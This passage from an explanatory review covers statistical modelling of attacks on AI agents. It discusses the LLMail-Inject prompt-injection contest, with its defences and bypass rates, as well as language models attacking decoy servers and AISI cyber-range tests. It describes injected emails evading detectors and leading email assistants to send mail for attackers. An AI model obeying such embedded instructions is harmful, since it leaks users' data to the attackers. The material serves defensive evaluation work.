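*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) found more support for the first-order chain, which had the best BIC in the large majority of runs when fitted to hidden states inferred from reasoning models. The paper also used a check that is easy to apply to attacks. In a first-order chain with constant probabilities, the matrix of two-step probabilities must equal the square of the one-step matrix. The email assistant's chain predicts that 36% of attacks now in "injected" will be in "persistent" two requests later. If the figure in a large set of records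 were 25%, the chain would be wrong, even if every one-step probability matched the data.

### What would have to change for attacks

TRACETOCHAIN models whether an agent completes a task that its user wants done. Using it for attacks would require changes to most of its parts:

| Part | Ordinary tasks | Attacks on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| States | Groups of similar events | Events plus stored notes, scheduled tasks and credentials |
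| Endings | Success or failure | Harm, detection and abandonment as separate endings |
| Smoothing | One imaginary observation for every move | None for moves that the system blocks, and a justified value for rare ones |
| Resampling | Single runs | All runs by one attacker or from one scenario together |
| Pooling | All runs of a framework | Separate estimates for each combination of attacker policy and defence |

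Defining the states would be the hardest part. Software that groups events by their features would put a clean agent in the same state as one with a dormant hostile note in its memory. Comparing models by AIC might reveal the resulting dependence on the past, but it could not identify the missing variable. Someone would have to inspect the memory and add its contents to the record.

The paper includes a useful test for hidden differences between attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $R$, then $k$ attempts all succeed with probability $R^k$. Suppose testers try each attack twice and 30% of single attempts succeed. Both attempts should then succeed for 9% of attacks. If both succeed for 25%, some attacks or targets are much easier than others, and one chain should not represent them all.

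### Four AI attackers and one target

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) shows why separate estimates are needed. The attackers were language models, and the target was a decoy server with three deliberately weak services, not an AI system. Each of four models attacked the server 100 times, with the same instructions and at most 25 turns per run. The table gives the number of runs by how many services the model broke into.

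| Attacking model | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |

All four models are now well behind the strongest ones, so their success rates are weak evidence about current attackers, and the differences between the models are more useful. Qwen declared the job finished too early in 52 runs, while GPT-4o-mini ran out of turns in 23. Runs by the same model also varied. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences of attack phases in its 100 runs, compared with 48 for Gemini.

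Erdem fitted a first-order Markov chain to each model's attack phases. After a turn spent attacking the remote-login service, Claude always moved on to exploring what it had gained access to. GPT-4o-mini did so with probability 0.42, stayed in the same phase with probability 0.31, and otherwise mostly switched to other services. Even though the server's weaknesses were the same, a transition matrix estimated from one attacker would be badly wrong for the other.

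The matrices also reflect how Erdem ran the tests. Each state is the phase the model reported, which was not verified against the server. When a model spent three turns in a row attacking the same service, the control program told it to move on. The chance of leaving a phase therefore depended on how long the model had been in it, which a first-order chain of phases cannot represent. Erdem also ran Claude at a higher temperature than the other models, which makes output more random, and so treats its matrix as a description and not as part of a controlled comparison.

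Claude's "refused" state had a 0.88 probability of leading to itself, and an early draft reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. When Erdem checked the records, all 91 supposed refusals turned out to be error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers. The 0.88 therefore measured how long an overload tended to last. These errors had also cut 39 runs short. All 58 runs without such an error broke into all three services. Counting the shortened runs as failures puts Claude's success rate at 61%, well below Gemini's, while excluding every run with an error puts it at 100%. The 100% figure may be too high, because longer runs had more chances to meet an error and be excluded.

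Overloads became more common as the tests went on. Claude broke into the web service in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50. The pooled rate is 69%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 77%, which excludes both of those rates. The interval is calculated as if the rate were constant, so it cannot show that the rate changed.

Pooling the attackers causes a similar problem. Across all 400 runs, 57% broke into all three services. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 52% to 62%. But a defender who wants to know how a fifth model would do has data on only four attackers. Treating the four success rates as a random sample of attackers gives an interval of 18% to 96% for the average attacker, and an individual model could fall outside that interval.

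## Testing predictions on attacks the model has not seen

Erdem's data on four attackers are a poor guide to a fifth. Most defenders face the same problem, since future attacks may come from people and programs that no existing record describes. Tests of a model differ greatly in how closely they match this situation, and the table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves untested |
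|---|---|---|
| A simulation reproduces the model's formulas | The algebra and code are right | The assumptions, because the simulation shares them |
| The model fits the data used to build it | The model can describe those attacks | Whether it can predict any others |
| The model predicts runs held back from the same tests | Forecasts for the same attackers, target and defence | A change in any of the three |
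| The model predicts results for new attackers or a new defence | Forecasts across changes of the kind tested | Larger changes and real working conditions |
| The model predicts incidents in real use | Risk estimates for that deployment while conditions last | Other deployments |

The main model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) describes software flaws that attract more attackers while they wait for repair. If the number of attackers on each flaw grows at rate $\kappa$, the expected number of exploits is finite only when $\kappa$ is below both the rate at which the defender discovers each flaw and the spare capacity for repairs. A simulation with the same constant rates would confirm this, as Majumdar and Chavan's simulations confirmed their formulas, but only data on real attackers could show whether their numbers grow in this way.

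TRACETOCHAIN went further by predicting runs that were not used to fit its model, but those runs came from the same simulated agents as the fitting data. Predicting new attackers is harder, and the best public data for testing such predictions come from a contest.

### An open contest against an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant. A participant wrote one email, and a simulated user then made a fixed request, such as for a summary of recent mail. The attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to detect it, and the assistant called its send-mail tool with the address and content the attacker wanted.

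The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 621 registered participants, 292 teams and 370,724 submissions. It had 40 versions of the task, which combined four retrieval settings, two target models (GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3-medium) and five defences. The defences were:

- spotlighting, which marks the emails as data and tells the model not to obey them;
- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft text classifier;
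- TaskTracker, which checks the model's internal activations for signs that outside text has changed its task;
- a language model acting as judge;
- all four together.

Participants knew how the defences worked, learned which conditions each email had met and faced no penalty for failure, so they could adapt their attacks. The contest results can be used to test predicted probabilities of passing each stage. Because the assistant started afresh with each submission, the results don't show how long a hostile note persists or what happens when an attack returns to an earlier state.

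| Phase 1 outcome | Submissions | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | |
| Retrieved | 362,000 | 98% |
| Also undetected | 180,000 | 50% |
| Also called the tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Also used the right address | 6,100 | 85% |
| Also sent the right content | 3,000 | 49% |

These are the conditional rates that the chain rule requires, and they multiply to 0.8%. Across all retrieved emails, about 50% were undetected and 6.7% led to a tool call with the right address and content. Multiplying these unconditional rates, as if the two events were independent, gives a success rate of 3.3% per retrieved email, four times the true rate. The result is too high because detected emails led to tool calls more often than undetected ones. The organisers ran the assistant even on emails that a defence had detected, and 34,000 of those 183,000 emails (19%) led to a tool call, compared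 with 4% of the undetected ones.

Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off between avoiding detection and getting the assistant to act. Some of the dependence may instead arise because participants sometimes sent emails that were not attacks, to see how the defences responded. Such emails would tend to pass undetected and fail to trigger any action.

The contest also tests the constant-hazard formula. Teams that eventually beat the text classifier sent an average of 89 emails per task before their first success, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation of these counts would be about equal to the average. The reported spreads, apparently standard deviations, are larger, at 426, 519 and 948. They also exceed the average within each retrieval setting, so no single constant rate fits. The figures don't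 show how much of the variation comes from skill, learning or differences between tasks.

### Forecasting the second phase

The second phase ran from March to April 2025, with 218 more participants in 110 more teams and 90,916 submissions. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, give the share of all submissions that met each condition:

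| Phase | Retrieved | Bypassed the defence | Called the tool | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.74% | 50.62% | 11.11% | 0.814% |
| 2 | 99.88% | 48.50% | 6.31% | 0.337% |

Dividing each column by the one before it can give the wrong rate for a step, because the columns are not nested. The 11.11% includes tool calls from detected emails, so dividing it by 50.62% gives 22% for a step whose true rate was 4%. A valid chain can go from "retrieved" to "called the tool" to "full success", because each later condition requires the one before it.

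In phase 1, 97.74% of emails were retrieved and 0.814% fully succeeded, so 0.833% of retrieved emails fully succeeded. If that rate had held in phase 2, where 99.88% of emails were retrieved, 0.83% of all emails would have fully succeeded, or about 756. Only about 306 did, so the forecast was about 2.5 times the actual number.

The forecast failed at two steps of the valid chain. The share of retrieved emails that led to a tool call fell from 11.4% to 6.3%, and the share of tool calls that became full successes fell from 7.3% to 5.3%. The close match between the forecast bypass rate (50.62%) and the observed rate (48.50%) means little, because the two phases counted different tasks. Spotlighting does not detect anything, so phase 1 counted every email sent to a spotlighting-only task as undetected, while phase 2 appears to have had no such tasks.

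### What changed between the phases

The organisers changed many things at once. They kept only the two retrieval settings in which the email always reaches the model. They updated the text classifier, used newer models for TaskTracker, rewrote the judge's prompt, gave the assistant defensive instructions in every task and removed special tokens from the emails. They also added a blocklist to stop successful phase 1 attacks and paraphrases of them. Abdelnabi and colleagues say they cannot determine how much each change contributed to the lower success rate.

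The change in retrieval settings alone makes the overall rates hard to compare. One of the dropped settings required the attacker to extract a figure from another email, which was the harder task for attackers of Phi-3. But for GPT-4o-mini, the lowest team success rate was in one of the remaining settings. A fairer forecast would use only the phase 1 submissions for the two remaining settings, weighted to match phase 2's mix of target models.

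The attackers changed too. After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran several detectors on the emails that had led to a tool call in each phase. Each row uses the same detector, so differences within a row come from the emails.

| Detector | Missed in phase 1 emails | Missed in phase 2 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 39.6% | 57.5% |
| Text classifier, updated version | 32.2% | 51.3% |
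| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 11.9% | 0.2% |

The later emails were harder for the text classifiers to detect but easier for TaskTracker, so multiplying every transition probability in the old chain by a single factor for attacker skill would not correct it. Results can differ even more between sets of attacks. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded less than 5% of the time on older benchmarks and 32% of the time with emails from the contest.

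Chance is also harder to rule out than one might expect from the number of submissions. If all 90,916 were independent, the gap between 756 and 306 successes would be about 16 standard errors. But suppose the 110 new teams made all the submissions, about 830 each, and results within a team had a correlation of 0.08. The design effect would then be 67, and the gap would shrink to about two standard errors. The released data include the team behind each submission, so an analyst could estimate the actual correlation.

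### Classifiers on random splits and across phases

Hashmi and colleagues trained text classifiers to predict from an email's wording whether it would pass a given stage. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifier for tool calls scored 0.527 when they split the data at random, but only 0.077 when they trained it on phase 1 and tested it on phase 2. For full success, the score fell from 0.167 to zero. Choosing the best cut-offs for phase 2 in hindsight raised the phase 2 scores only to 0.137 for tool calls and 0.024 for full success.

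A random split makes the test too easy because teams often submitted many versions of the same email. Some versions end up in the training data and others in the test data, so a classifier can do well by recognising near-copies. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting by team and phase to reduce this problem.

Hashmi and colleagues also trained classifiers only on emails that had reached the previous stage:

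| Prediction | F1, random split | F1, phase 1 to phase 2 | AUC, phase 1 to phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass, given retrieval | 0.814 | 0.413 | 0.455 |
| Tool call, given bypass | 0.394 | 0.053 | 0.704 |
| Right address, given tool call | 0.969 | 0.939 | 0.625 |
| Right content, given tool call | 0.874 | 0.814 | 0.668 |

They conclude that the later stages are more predictable, but the high F1 scores may mostly reflect how common those outcomes are. In phase 1, about 84% of tool calls used the right address, so always predicting "right", regardless of the email, would give an F1 score of 0.91. AUC, in the last column, is less sensitive to how common an outcome is. It is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The address and content classifiers had slightly lower AUCs than the classifier for tool calls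 after a bypass.

None of these scores tests a Markov chain or the Markov property. A classifier uses an email's wording to predict whether it will pass a stage, whereas a chain predicts what share of emails will pass. A simple chain gives every email in the same state the same probability, so it cannot rank them, but its forecast of the total could still be exactly right. A classifier that ranks emails well could still get the total badly wrong.

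For a chain, a random split is an even weaker test. Two random halves of phase 1 would typically differ in success rate by about 0.03 percentage points, because they contain the same mix of teams, tasks and defences. The chain would almost certainly predict one half well from the other, but its forecast for phase 2 was off by about 0.5 percentage points.

### Attackers that improve

The contest's attackers were people, but a defender may also face automated attackers that change with every new model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures such changes by having AI models attack simulated company networks. The targets are ordinary computers, so the success rates do not apply to attacks on AI agents. However, the tests show how quickly an estimate for one attacker can go out of date.

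AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model finished a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later saved version of the model finished the same attack in 6 of 10 runs. Both versions are called Claude Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI attributes some of the disagreement about the model's abilities to people having tested different versions.

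With ten runs each, the 95% intervals are 11% to 60% for the earlier checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the later one. If the two were equally capable, a gap in success rates at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 37% of the time. Reports can also differ on the count for a single model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 successes in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same attack, while AISI's later post gives 3 in 10. The later Mythos checkpoint also finished a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, and the earlier one had never completed it. This makes a real improvement more plausible than the first comparison alone does.

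An analyst could try to account for improving AI cyber capabilities in the model, but that trend needs testing too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and two models then substantially exceeded that trend as well. At the first rate, task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year, compared with 5.9-fold at the second.

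AISI wrongly forecast how models would perform on its hardest test, Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so a success rate fitted to the older model would have been zero.

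The two successful models still differed in speed, with median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also lists important limits on the result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attacks. A router error also let the models reach protected services without first compromising the outer computers. In a staged model, that error adds a transition between stages that the designers did not know about, so a forecast based on the intended design would have left it out.

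### Honeypots and incident records

A model that makes accurate predictions about new attackers in a contest may still fail in real use. In their slides on the LAAS group's own measures, Deswarte and Kaâniche ask whether the model is valid in the real world and propose collecting data with honeypots, systems set up to be probed or attacked so that researchers can watch. They hoped to learn about attackers' methods and the timing of attacks, but did not expect the data to give plausible attack rates or distributions of effort.

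A honeypot, such as a decoy email assistant, can record failed attacks as well as successful ones. It could log every message it received and how far each attack got. The resulting rates would describe only the attackers who found the decoy, and some skilled attackers might recognise and avoid it. The decoy would also need simulated users. If they asked about invoices more often than real employees do, an attacker's stored note about invoices would cause harm sooner than in a real office.

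Incident records come from real use, but they usually leave out failed attacks. Twelve reported leaks could have come from a hundred hostile emails or a hundred thousand, so the records are not enough to calculate a success rate or to compare the success rates of different routes. Suppose attackers send 1,000 emails meant to store a note, 2% of which eventually cause a leak, and 9,000 meant to cause a leak immediately, 0.2% of which succeed. The records will contain 20 leaks by the first route and 18 by the second, even though each attempt by the first route is ten times as likely to cause a leak. Nassi and colleagues' counts of incidents by number of stages have the same limitation.

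The count of successes is also often incomplete, because some leaks go unnoticed. A defender can estimate how many by running harmless test attacks through the real system. If monitoring detects 30 of 50 test leaks, then 12 recorded leaks from real attacks suggest about 20 in total, provided real leaks are as easy to detect as test leaks.

To get a denominator, the defender has to record everything the agent reads and check a random sample for hostile content. If 5 of 10,000 sampled emails are hostile, a mailbox system that handles 2 million emails a year receives about 1,000 hostile ones. That estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 400 to 2,300, but it lets the defender convert a list of incidents into a rate and compare that rate with a model's prediction.

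### A detector still waiting for data

A lack of suitable records can prevent testing altogether. *ChainWatch*, the proposed detector based on a hidden Markov model, has been designed but not yet built. The paper says that no existing benchmark provides the labelled sessions it needs, in which individually harmless tool calls add up to an attack. Instead of running a test, the paper traces five attacks from earlier research through the design by hand, and each one triggers a critical alert.

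This is weaker than fitting a model to data. The authors derived the design's features from documented attacks and made its observation window longer than such attacks, so similar attacks are likely to trigger its rules. The feature values in the examples are illustrative. The authors included no ordinary sessions, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and they acknowledge that one of the rules could flag legitimate work involving several services.

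The authors also assign the stages in the examples themselves instead of using the Markov model. Two of the five attacks jump three stages at once, but the design treats jumps of more than two stages as unlikely. A working version might therefore assign different stages to those calls, which could change the alerts that depend on the stages. The authors plan to test the design on a benchmark of multi-turn attacks.

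### A protocol for testing a staged model

A team with a working agent can run a much stronger test without waiting for real incidents:

1. Define the states, the possible moves, the length of a step and the rule for deciding which state the agent is in. Record the versions of the agent, its tools and its defences, and keep them fixed during the test.
2. Before any attack begins, write down a probability for each transition and for harm within a stated number of attempts. Do this both with and without the defence under study.
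3. Recruit attackers who contributed nothing to the data used for fitting. Tell them how the defence works, show them the results of their attempts and let them adapt within a fixed budget.
4. Log every attempt, including those that fail at the first stage, along with the attacker's identity and the contents of the agent's memory.
5. Score the probabilities against the results, stage by stage and for the whole attack.
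6. Give the same score to a simple baseline, such as the overall success rate in the previous test.

Forecasting each stage separately reveals errors that would cancel out in a forecast for the whole attack. If two stages each succeed 20% of the time and a model predicts 10% for one and 40% for the other, its 4% forecast for both succeeding is correct. Using the model to choose which stage to defend could still lead to the wrong choice.

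In the third step, adding attackers usually helps more than adding attempts per attacker. With a correlation of 0.08 again, 1,000 attempts from ten attackers are equivalent to about 112 independent attempts, while 1,000 attempts from 100 attackers are equivalent to about 580.

The choice of score matters when success is rare. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The log score is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of what happened. Lower is better for both. The table shows both scores, multiplied by 1,000, for forecasts for phase 2 of LLMail-Inject.

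| Forecast success rate for every email | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, "attacks never succeed" | 3.370 | Infinite |
| 0.814%, the phase 1 average | 3.381 | 24.36 |
| 0.832%, the phase 1 chain with phase 2's retrieval rate | 3.383 | 24.47 |
| 0.337%, the actual rate, known only afterwards | 3.359 | 22.55 |

By the Brier score, the chain does worse than a forecast that gives every attack zero chance of success. The log score gives that forecast an infinite penalty because 306 attacks succeeded, so the log score is the safer choice for rare harm. The chain also does slightly worse than the phase 1 average on both scores. Its only new information was the higher retrieval rate, which raised its forecast while the true rate fell.

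A team whose forecast fails can refit the model to the new attacks. The team then needs another group of attackers for the next test, because the first group's attacks were used to fit the model.
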